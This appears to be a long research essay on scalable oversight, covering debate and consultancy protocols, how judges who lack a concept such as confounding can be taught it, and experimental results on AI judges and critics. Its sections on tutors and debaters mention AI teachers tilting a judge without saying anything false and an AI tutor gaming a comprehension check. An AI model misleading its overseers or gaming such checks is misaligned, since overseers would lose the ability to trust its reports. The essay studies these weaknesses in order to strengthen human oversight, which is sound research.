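# Teaching a human judge new concepts during an oversight protocol

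## When a judge lacks the concept a verdict turns on

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that asks how people can supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train these systems, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that rate well. Scalable oversight is needed because when raters can't tell a good answer from a bad one, training rewards whatever looks good to them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the usual picture as a weak but trusted judge who has to get useful work out of a powerful model that nobody has reason to trust.

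An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure for doing this. It settles who speaks, in what order, and what the judge gets to see. The judge is the person who gives the verdict, and who knows less about the question than the AI does. (Experimenters often let a weaker AI model stand in for that person.)

### Debate and consultancy

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models through debate. Two AI systems see a question, state opposing answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. Because one side's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive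 in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge reads a single line of attack and reply, in which each debater has reason to choose the strongest move available, rather than a survey of the world's destinations.

Experimenters compare debate with consultancy, a simpler arrangement in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the experimenters assign the AI the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. When the consultant has the wrong answer, nobody contradicts it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that in earlier experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

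Debate rests on the hope that judging an argument takes less ability than producing one. In the standard example from computer science, which *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also uses, finding values that make a long logical formula true can take an enormous search, but once the AI supplies the values, a person can put them in and check. Irving and colleagues extend the idea to answers that are too hard for a person to check even with an explanation. A second AI points out flaws in the answer. If those flaws are also hard to check, the first AI points out flaws in the second's criticisms, and the exchange continues until it reaches something the person can decide. This depends on what they call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

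They also give the hope a mathematical form. Let H be a judge who reads a statement, does a modest amount of work and answers true or false. Alone, H can settle only the questions it can answer directly. If an AI may supply evidence x, the judge can settle any question q of the form "there is an x for which H(q, x) is true", a class computer scientists call NP. If an opponent may then answer with any y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true". Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can bring the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in every game with a suitable limit on turns.

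Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to go that far. The theorem guarantees that a suitable judge exists for each such problem, but anyone who runs a real debate has to work with the judges available.

### What the judge must already understand

*Confirmation bias* notes that debate can succeed only if truthful arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. A truthful argument has no obvious advantage of this kind if the judge cannot follow it.

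The one machine experiment in the 2018 proposal avoids this problem by using a judge that already had the relevant concepts. Two AI players looked at a handwritten digit and argued for different labels by revealing three pixels each to a judge that could not see the picture. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when shown six that the players had picked. Irving and colleagues had trained this judge beforehand to recognise digits from scattered pixels, so it lacked only information about the particular picture. In many later experiments, the judge likewise lacks information rather than concepts, because the debaters can read a document that it cannot.

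A judge with a concept gap lacks an idea needed to weigh the arguments, rather than a fact or a document. Irving and colleagues considered a hard case, in which the debaters argue over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never met. The debaters narrow their dispute to one step. Both accept that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. But Alice, one of the debaters, denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has no idea what a functor is can still see that Alice has lost, because the free functor's uniqueness follows from the three accepted statements by logical form alone.

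They expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and it should. It works because the reasoning is mechanical, but people routinely reason with concepts that nobody can reduce to rules, as the same paper acknowledges. A debater who needs unfamiliar machinery must first convince the judge that it is sound, "which might prove to be impossible." Within months, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised the related question of whether debate's central assumption holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check.

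### The kidney-stone data

A small medical example shows a concept gap without involving functors. In *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy, and extracorporeal shockwave lithotripsy*, Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986) compared ways of removing kidney stones. They counted a treatment as a success if, after three months, the stones had gone or had shrunk to less than 2 mm. Treatment A is open surgery, and treatment B is percutaneous nephrolithotomy, an operation through a small incision. Each treatment had 350 patients, and B succeeded more often overall. Splitting the patients by stone size reverses the result.

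| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. The idea that explains it is the confounder, a variable that influences both which treatment a patient gets and how well the patient does. Here the confounder was stone size. Doctors tried to avoid open surgery except for patients with very large stones, as Léon Bottou explains in the online essay *Confounding*, so 263 of A's patients had large stones, compared with 80 of B's. Large stones are also harder to treat. Across both treatments, 72% of large-stone cases succeeded, compared with 88% of small-stone cases. A's overall success rate is low mainly because more of its patients had large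 stones. In *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, Bonovas and Piovani (2023) attribute the paradox in general to an overlooked confounder that is unevenly distributed between the groups.

A fair comparison gives both treatments the same mix of patients. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones. Applying each treatment's success rates for small and large stones to that mix gives about 83% for A and 78% for B, almost exactly the reverse of the raw totals. *Causal Confirmation Measures* makes the same kind of adjustment and also puts A ahead.

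So on these figures the answer is A, with some reservations. Bottou's essay notes that there could be another confounder, such as whether an experienced surgeon was available, and that only randomly assigning patients would rule this out. "Better" here also means only that one of these two options had a higher success rate. Open surgery cost nearly twice as much as the keyhole operation, and a third treatment, which breaks up stones with shock waves, succeeded in 92% of the patients who received it.

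The table should be split by stone size because stone size came before the treatment, but not every table should be split. Suppose instead that doctors had assigned patients by coin toss and that, with every number unchanged, the rows recorded something the treatment affected, such as whether the patient escaped infection in the week after the operation. Now 270 of B's patients escape infection against 87 of A's, and patients who escape it do much better. Comparing the treatments separately among infected and uninfected patients would leave out B's main benefit, which is preventing infection. Patients can't choose whether they will be infected when they choose a treatment, so the totals are the right guide and B wins. The two cases differ only in causal order, which the table does not record.

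A loose definition of confounding would therefore mislead a judge. Julious and Mullee (1994) analysed the kidney-stone study in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, and Charig (1995), in a reply letter with the same title, quotes their definition: confounding occurs when the exposure (here, the treatment) and the outcome are both strongly associated with a third variable. The infections in the invented version fit that definition as well as stone size does, so a judge who had learned only this would split the table both times and get the second case wrong.

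### Adding a lesson to the protocol

Two debaters argue about which of two kidney stone treatments works better. The debater for A shows that A had the higher success rate for both small and large stones. The debater for B answers that B succeeded for 289 patients and A for only 273, out of the same number treated. Every statement is true, and the judge can check the arithmetic. The debaters may also agree that doctors saw the size of the stone before they chose the treatment, but the judge still has to know why that matters. A judge who lacks the concept of a confounder sees one comparison that covers every patient and another that divides them for reasons that sound like special pleading, and so picks B.

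Errors caused by a missing concept are worse than ordinary slips because judges who lack the concept will tend to go wrong in the same direction wherever it matters. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has sketched a safety case for debate, which is a structured argument that a system trained through debate would be safe enough to use. The team assumes that judges' random errors average out over training and worries about systematic ones, which are the kind a missing concept produces. It names good human input as a key assumption and probably one of the hardest to secure. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges as one remedy for biased judging, but ten judges who have never learned what a confounder is will probably all vote for B. They also propose saving human time by training a model to predict human verdicts, but that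 model would learn the same mistake.

Another suggestion in the same list is that "It may be possible to teach people to be better judges". That suggestion is about judging in general, whereas a lesson is only the part of a protocol that explains new concepts to the judge before the verdict. A good debater would try to explain confounding during the argument, but the judge would then be learning the concept from someone with a stake in how it applies, while an opponent disputed it. A protocol with a separate lesson runs in five stages.

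1. Diagnosis. The designers find out whether the judge lacks a concept, and which one. A judge who has simply not seen the figures by stone size needs the table and no lesson.
2. Lesson. A teacher explains what a confounder is, and how it differs from an effect of the treatment. The teacher may be the AI, its opponent or a separate tutor.
3. Comprehension check. The judge takes a test on the concept and must pass it before going on.
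4. Argument. The debate or consultancy takes place on the original question, and the two sides can now use the concept without stopping to define it.
5. Verdict. The judge picks an answer.

A drawback of teaching the concept before the argument is that someone must know in advance which concept the judge will need. This is a little easier in debate, because both sides state their answers at the start and the choice of concept could wait until then. A teacher can also use the lesson to tilt the judge towards one verdict without saying anything false.

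Some concepts may be impossible to teach in any lesson. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set a demanding standard for oversight, under which human feedback should be as good as the person would give after understanding all of the AI's reasons and reflecting without limit. They also acknowledge that an AI may act on concepts that can't be described succinctly in words and can be learned only from experience. Confounding, by contrast, can be explained in a page, so it is an easy test case.

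Few experiments have tested such lessons directly. The nearest recent evidence is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), in which Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited people with no expertise in ten scientific and technological topics that few of the public know well. The judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of an AI model, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. People can evidently benefit from a debate on an unfamiliar subject without a lesson beforehand, although 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The judges may also have learned something they could reuse, since their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4% when the second question concerned a related point that the debate had not covered. Carro and colleagues describe this as transfer,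 but they report a p-value of 1.0, so the result gives no statistical evidence that the rise was more than chance.

Other experiments include training that explains how to take part but does not teach new concepts. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), participants checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences. They first completed a tutorial, which covered the task, the length of the session and the pay, and then had to answer every question on a comprehension quiz correctly.

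## Deciding whether a lesson is needed

A judge who gives a wrong verdict may lack a fact, a skill or a concept. In the kidney-stone debate, a judge who has not seen the results by stone size lacks a fact, and one who can't work out a success rate from them lacks a skill. Only a judge who has seen the results, can work out the rates and still sees no reason to split the patients needs a lesson on confounding. Lessons take the judge's time and give the teacher a chance to influence the verdict, so it makes sense to try simpler remedies first.

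### Missing facts

Most early experiments on debate created the gap between judge and debaters by hiding a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue over questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. A round of debate therefore revealed at most about 1.8% of a typical story.

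The judge gave a probability for each answer, revised it after every round, and decided when to stop. The score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stayed at 50% scored −1, and one who reached 90% on the right answer after two extra rounds scored about −0.25. Without the penalty for extra rounds, judges could have continued until the debaters had quoted the whole story.

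Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of task in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%.

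These judges lacked the text. Michael and colleagues used questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and most readers with only 45 seconds had answered incorrectly. A judge who read the story would probably have found the answer without learning a new concept.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested debate both with and without information hidden from the judge. The experiment covered nine tasks with 128 questions each, and AI models played every role. In the reading tasks, only the debaters saw the article. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and college-level subjects, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was often a weaker model. Debate helped when the article was hidden, although a judge that read the article did better still. When nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage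 over answering alone.

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but half of the consultants were arguing for the wrong answer, which makes consultancy easy to beat. The experimenters also suspect that their judge models were trained mainly to answer questions directly and were poorly prepared to judge debates. Even so, the results suggest that much of the earlier success came from getting hidden evidence to the judge. If the judge lacks a document, the obvious remedy is to provide it, but debate is useful when the document is too long for the judge to read.

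### Missing skills

A judge can have every relevant fact and still be unable to find the flaw in an answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One AI model, the proposer, wrote an answer and defended it. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. Neither had to argue for a position it thought was wrong. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the same judge also ruled on answers that the proposer defended without a critic.

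The experimenters scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns of the table show the share of correct verdicts reviewed by the experimenters in which the judge had done its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
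|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judges tended to summarise its objections without testing them. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were absent in the same pairings, it is unclear which matters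 more. In all five, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but that alone was not enough to make the critic useful.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a success and a failure. One problem asked for a tree whose "subtree sizes" add up to a given total. A tree is a diagram in which a top node branches into others, and a node's subtree size counts the node itself and every node below it. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is five: three for the top node and one for each of two nodes directly beneath it. The proposer's program would accept a request for a total of three. Without the critic, the judge worked through the sample cases and approved the program. When the critic explained the minimum and supplied a failing case, the judge worked through that case and rejected the program.

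In the failure, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong result when its input was 0. The judge's table of checks included a special rule for 0 that the program did not have, and the judge confidently overruled the critic. The judge already had the objection it needed, and would have seen that the objection was right if it had followed the code.

The critic's first message accounted for nearly all the benefit. When the experimenters removed the later speeches in the three successful pairings, the judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. A specific objection lets the judge make a small check instead of a hard search, and further argument adds little after that check. Adding a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, since it supplied more advocacy and no independent criticism.

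A judge who can follow a counterexample but would never have found it therefore needs a critic more than a lesson. However, the judges tested were AI models, and a program could check the answers to their tasks. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic might also expose a hidden confounder in a scientific experiment, but they did not test this. A critic alone may not be enough in that case, because a judge who doesn't know what a confounder is can't tell whether the objection is sound.

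### Missing concepts

A judge who lacks a concept could in principle look it up. The best-known evidence on how well this works comes from *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with four possible answers each. People who held or were studying for doctorates in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions in their own fields. Other experts in the same field answered 65% correctly. Experts from other fields answered only 34% correctly, where guessing would give 25%, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

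Highly educated non-experts scored 9 points above chance after half an hour of research, while experts scored 40 points above it. This is discouraging for any protocol that leaves judges to teach themselves, but it does not show how much a lesson could achieve. The question writers were trying to defeat web searches, and many of the questions require skills that take years of practice. The non-experts also had no teacher to tell them which concept mattered, and they may have spent much of their half hour trying to find out.

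Designers who suspect that a judge lacks a concept can test for it with two cases that look alike, such as the kidney-stone table split by stone size and the same table split by infection. A judge who understands confounding picks treatment A in the first case and treatment B in the second. A judge who picks the same treatment both times is probably relying on the numbers without understanding confounding, and extra documents or better arithmetic won't help.

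### A formal checker and the Riemann hypothesis

Sometimes a judge can do without a concept because a machine can check the answer. For example, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and he wrote no conventional paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments, and that this is probably more Lean than people had ever written.

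Alpöge also published a four-page note, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In it, Alpöge describes steering the work towards a combination of two ideas he knew from a simpler setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." For example, for a sum over prime numbers of length X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X of mathematical transformations called theta lifts. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports a footnote in which Alpöge concedes that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

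Judging this argument by reading it would take a very long lesson. Alpöge's work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Yet mathematicians accepted the proof within a day. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof spells out every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer can check each step, and in Lean a small program called the kernel does this. The kernel's check does not depend on whether a person or an AI found the argument, or whether anybody understands it.

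The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds. These grounds come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post published eight days before the proof.

1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis correctly.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
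4. The proof is valid.

Software can settle the last three. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the compilation of all 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matched the intended statement. Lean has had bugs, so several teams ran checkers written by different people in different programming languages, because one version is unlikely to share another's bug (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory itself is sound.

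People still had to confirm that the formal statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis. It says that if the zeta function equals zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. If somebody had instead written a statement that covered only numbers whose real part is greater than 1, it would be trivially true, because the zeta function has no zeros there. Lean would accept a proof of it, but the Riemann hypothesis would remain open.

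In this case the risk was small. The statement belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the work behind it the year before, so nobody wrote the statement to suit Alpöge's proof. Other results offer less assurance. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code, and Xena noted in November that nobody had yet tested that code systematically.

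The checker greatly reduces the need for concepts but does not remove it. A person who confirms the statement has to understand the zeta function but not theta lifts. A judge who trusts the experts behind Mathlib can ignore both. This works for deciding whether the hypothesis is true, but a judge who had to decide which of two explanations of the proof was better would still need to understand the mathematics.

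Most oversight questions lack a checker because nobody can state them exactly, or because the answer depends on facts about the world. Lean could confirm that A has the higher success rate for each stone size and B the higher rate overall, and could verify a theorem that, under certain assumptions, the comparison by stone size gives the treatment's true effect. But Lean could not establish whether doctors saw the stone size before choosing a treatment, or whether they also sent the frailest patients to one surgeon. Whoever wrote the formal statement would also have to decide which comparison answers the question, and that requires the concept the judge is missing. Research proposals, experimental designs and long-term plans raise the same difficulties.

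### Sub-questions, experts and passed checks

Designers can also try to split a question into parts that the judge already understands. For the kidney stones, they might ask whether doctors knew the stone size before choosing a treatment, whether more of A's patients had large stones, and whether large stones were harder to treat. Any careful reader of the records could answer these. But three answers of "yes" favour A only if the judge also knows how to combine them. The designers could supply a rule for doing so, although the judge would then be taking the rule on trust, and the designers would have to know in advance which questions to ask. In the debate about functors, ordinary logic supplied the rule, which is why the judge could manage without the concept. (Giving each part to a different judge adds errors of its own: in one set of experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive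 Proof* describes, the combined verdicts were unreliable.)

Hiring an expert judge is simpler than teaching a non-expert, because the expert already has the concept. The GPQA results show how large this advantage can be. But experts are expensive, training an AI system can require a great many verdicts, and each expert can judge only a narrow range of them. The non-experts who did so badly on GPQA were experts in other subjects. When an AI develops an argument as new as Alpöge's, there may be no expert to hire. Designers can still use the experts they have for the most important verdicts and to provide reliable answers for testing other judges.

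In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by contrast, the judge accepts an AI's claim only after it has passed enough checks, however persuasive the AI's explanation is. The judge rejects the claim if it fails a single check or if the rounds run out. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI says in reply.

Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the judge carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the judge carries it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by this bound. To accept a false claim at most 5% of the time, the judge must wait until the evidence reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

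Suppose an AI claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. Freivalds' check, a randomised shortcut, catches a wrong product at least half the time, so q is 0.5. If the judge makes no mistakes, each pass doubles the evidence, and five passes bring it to 32. If the judge carries out only 90% of checks correctly, each pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.82, and reaching 20 takes six passes. Each extra check also gives the judge another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. With six checks, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%.

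The method works badly when each check is unlikely to find a problem. The paper's main example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no clashes. If there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them, checking a requirement at random has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the problem. Even a judge who makes no mistakes needs 59 passed checks to reach the 5% standard, so checking all 20 requirements once would be quicker.

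This kind of protocol can replace a lesson if the judge can perform the checks and someone else has established how often they catch errors. It does not suit the kidney-stone question, because comparing random entries with hospital records could expose a falsified table, but there is no similar check for a misleading comparison of genuine figures. Explanations use up rounds and do not count as evidence under these rules, although they can help the judge decide what to check next. The judge's knowledge is fixed during the review in this model, so a lesson would have to come beforehand. There is also no evidence yet from people using the protocol. In simulations where AI models played both parts, the answers that passed were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

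### A decision procedure

To find out what judges lack, designers need a small set of similar questions whose answers they already know.

1. Look for a formal checker, or for checks that catch false answers at a known rate. If one exists, teach people only what they need to confirm the formal statement or carry out the checks.
2. Give the judges every relevant document. If they now answer well, they lacked facts. Where the documents are too long to read, use a debate with verified quotations.
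3. Add a single message from an independent critic, after confirming that the critic is better than the judges at spotting wrong answers. If the verdicts improve, the judges lacked a skill, and the critic can stay. Read their reasoning as well, because further rounds are unlikely to help judges who repeat the critic's objections without checking them.
4. If the judges still go wrong, give them pairs of cases that differ only in the suspected concept, like the two kidney-stone tables. Judges who treat both cases alike probably have a concept gap.
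5. See whether an expert could give the verdict at an acceptable cost, or whether familiar sub-questions would do. Sub-questions are enough only if the judges also understand how to combine the answers.
6. If neither is possible, write a lesson on the concept that the paired cases identified.

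## Choosing who teaches

Once paired cases have shown that judges need a lesson on confounding, the designers must choose who teaches it. The debaters know the dispute best, but each argues for a particular verdict. The designers could instead use a separate tutor with no stake in the verdict, if they can find one. Or each side can bring its own tutor, much as parties in court call opposing experts when the court has not appointed one.

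| | Debaters teach | Neutral tutor | Rival tutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the lesson | Both debaters, piece by piece, during the argument | One tutor, before the argument | One tutor for each side, before the argument |
| Reward | Winning the verdict | The judge's test score, or an accurate verdict | Winning the verdict for their side |
| What the teacher knows | The question, both answers and the opponent's arguments | Ideally, only which concepts to teach | The question, both answers and their own side |
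| Who may object | The opponent, in the next turn | Either debater, if the rules allow it | The other tutor |
| Typical failure | The judge can't tell explanation from advocacy | An error or a hidden lean reaches the judge unopposed | The judge gets two sound lessons and can't tell which applies |

### The debaters teach as they argue

Here the argument starts at once, and the debaters explain concepts as they come up. The kidney-stone debate might run as follows.

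1. A's debater presents the results by stone size, and B's debater answers with the totals.
2. A's debater has to explain why the totals mislead, and invents an example. Two treatments are equally good: each cures 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones. Doctors give the first treatment to 10 easy and 90 hard cases, and the second to 90 easy and 10 hard ones. The first cures 54 patients and the second cures 86.
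3. B's debater may object to the example, and A's debater may reply.
4. The judge gives a verdict.

The judge can check the example with a calculator, which matters because the debater who offers it wants A to win. The example proves that two equal treatments can end up 32 cures apart, but not that splitting a table is always right. If the rows recorded infection after the operation, as in the invented version of the case, A's debater could use the same numbers to defend the wrong answer. B's debater would have to explain that a treatment that keeps 90 patients free of infection, instead of 10, deserves credit for its 86 cures.

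With this arrangement, nobody has to guess in advance which concept the judge will need. But debaters have to fit both explanations and evidence into the same few turns, and a debater with the wrong answer has a reason to teach a version of the concept that favors that answer. In the infection case, the loose definition of a confounder as anything strongly associated with both treatment and outcome would greatly help A's debater.

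### How much judges learn from a debate

The experiment by Carro and colleagues, with 507 participants in five arms, is the closest test of this arrangement with people. For each of ten topics, including mirror molecules and exascale computing, the experimenters wrote a true and a false general statement and ten pairs of specific statements to go with them.

Participants first chose between the two general statements, then between two specific ones, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the main debate arm, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. In the consultancy arm, a single copy defended either the true specific statement or the false one. Another arm used a debate but ended with a question on a related point.

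| | Debate | Consultancy | Debate, related question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 | 89 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% | 50.6% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% |
| Right, then wrong | 4 people | 18 people | 11 people |
| Wrong, then right | 19 people | 16 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 | 53, then 57 |

The rise in the main debate arm was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but those judges had started below 50% and 10 points below the consultancy group, so a debate that merely confused them into guessing would also have raised their score. The pattern of switching is more convincing. Of the 54 debate judges who began with the wrong answer, 35% corrected it, while only 11% of the 38 who began with the right answer gave it up. Judges with a consultant switched from wrong to right (41%) about as often as from right to wrong (44%),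 and ended up much more confident.

Among judges who had started with the false general statement, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% with debate, but most of them still chose wrongly.

Carro and colleagues base their claim of transfer to related questions on final accuracy, which was almost the same as in the main debate arm. However, the 95% interval for the difference between the two arms runs from −15 to +13 points, so a large loss is still possible. The interval for the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. The questions before and after the debate also differed, so some of the rise could be because the later questions were easier.

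No arm had a separate lesson, so the experiment can't show whether one would have helped. Many of the general statements defined their subject in a clause, so judges in every arm had read a sentence of explanation before they started. Most of the disputes also concerned facts. In a debate about American policy on supersonic airliners, one side described Concorde's commercial service, and the other argued that there had been no working aircraft to ban. A judge can settle that without a new concept. A judge who concludes that Concorde flew commercially can also answer the related question, about whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight, without having learned a general idea.

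Judges might also explain things to one another. In another arm, small groups discussed the debate for 3 to 10 minutes after reading it, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Voting without discussion looked better. When the experimenters put people who had read the same debate into groups of three, majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

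### What competition can reveal

Economists have studied a similar hope, that people with a stake in a decision will together tell the decision-maker everything that matters. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the case where the decision-maker can verify what the parties say, and the danger is that they leave things out.

A single party is sometimes enough, because a decision-maker who knows which facts matter, knows what the party wants and thinks strategically can learn from what the party leaves out. If B's debater could have shown the results by stone size and didn't, those results probably favour A. Someone who lacks that knowledge or doesn't think strategically can't draw the inference, and Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between parties doesn't generally solve this problem. It can when the parties' interests are sufficiently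 opposed, and may then even remove the need for prior knowledge. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise their condition for full disclosure as requiring that some party want the truth known, whatever it is.

A debate between two answers seems to meet this condition. A's debater wants the judge to see the results by stone size and B's debater wants the judge to see the totals, so the judge sees both. If the rows recorded infection, B's debater would also tell the judge when the infections happened.

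But the judge still has to know what the facts mean, and much of this theory assumes this knowledge. Fluet and Lanzi (2026) state the assumption explicitly in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, where the parties to a trial can hide evidence but everyone knows what each piece would mean. Compte and Postlewaite criticise a common version of the assumption, in which the decision-maker knows exactly how signals relate to the truth. They call it unrealistic and warn that it can lead to unrealistic conclusions.

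Bayes' rule shows how a judge who lacks a concept can misweigh evidence. The odds on A after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if A is better divided by its probability if B is better. Suppose two judges see every fact in the records and start at even odds. The judge who understands confounding might give the results by stone size a ratio of 9, then give the totals a ratio of 1 because they add nothing, and end at 9 to 1, or 90% for A. The judge without the concept might give the results by stone size a ratio of 1 and the totals a ratio of one-third, and end at 25% for A.

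The debaters can also argue about the ratios, but the judge can't verify a ratio by looking it up. A worked example lets the judge check part of an explanation, but the rest is interpretation. So two of the conditions fail when the judge lacks the concept. The judge doesn't know which facts matter and can't verify the explanation that the verdict depends on. The debaters still have opposing interests, but this protects the judge much better against hidden facts than against bad explanations.

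Even the facts the debaters supply are incomplete. Perhaps the records can't settle the question, because the surgeons' experience could explain the whole difference. Each debater will raise that doubt about the other's figures, but neither wants the judge to conclude that the question is unsettled.

### A neutral tutor and its reward

A neutral tutor is supposed to supply the interpretation without asking for a verdict. For the kidney stones, the stages could be these.

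1. The designers ask the tutor to explain when to split a table of results and when to rely on the totals.
2. The tutor writes a lesson that does not mention kidney stones.
3. Both debaters read it and may point out errors, and the tutor may correct it or reply.
4. The judge reads the lesson, and the comprehension check and the debate follow.

The tutor is neutral only if it gains nothing from either side winning. Paying a human tutor a fixed fee does much to ensure this. An AI tutor learns to do whatever its training rewards, and the two obvious rewards have different faults.

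Rewarding the tutor for the judge's score on the comprehension check keeps the verdict out of the reward, but the tutor will then teach whatever the check measures. Suppose the check has ten tables and nine of them call for splitting. A tutor could get the judge to 90% with the rule "always split", which gives the wrong answer in the infection case. If five tables call for splitting and five for the totals, the same rule scores 50%. The designers also have to keep the questions from the tutor, or the lesson may turn into a list of answers.

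Rewarding accurate verdicts is closer to what the designers want, but it works only on questions whose answers they already know. It is also slow, because the verdict depends on the debaters as well as the lesson. By the usual statistical standards, the designers would need about 350 verdicts per lesson to distinguish one that brings judges to 70% accuracy from one that brings them to 60%.

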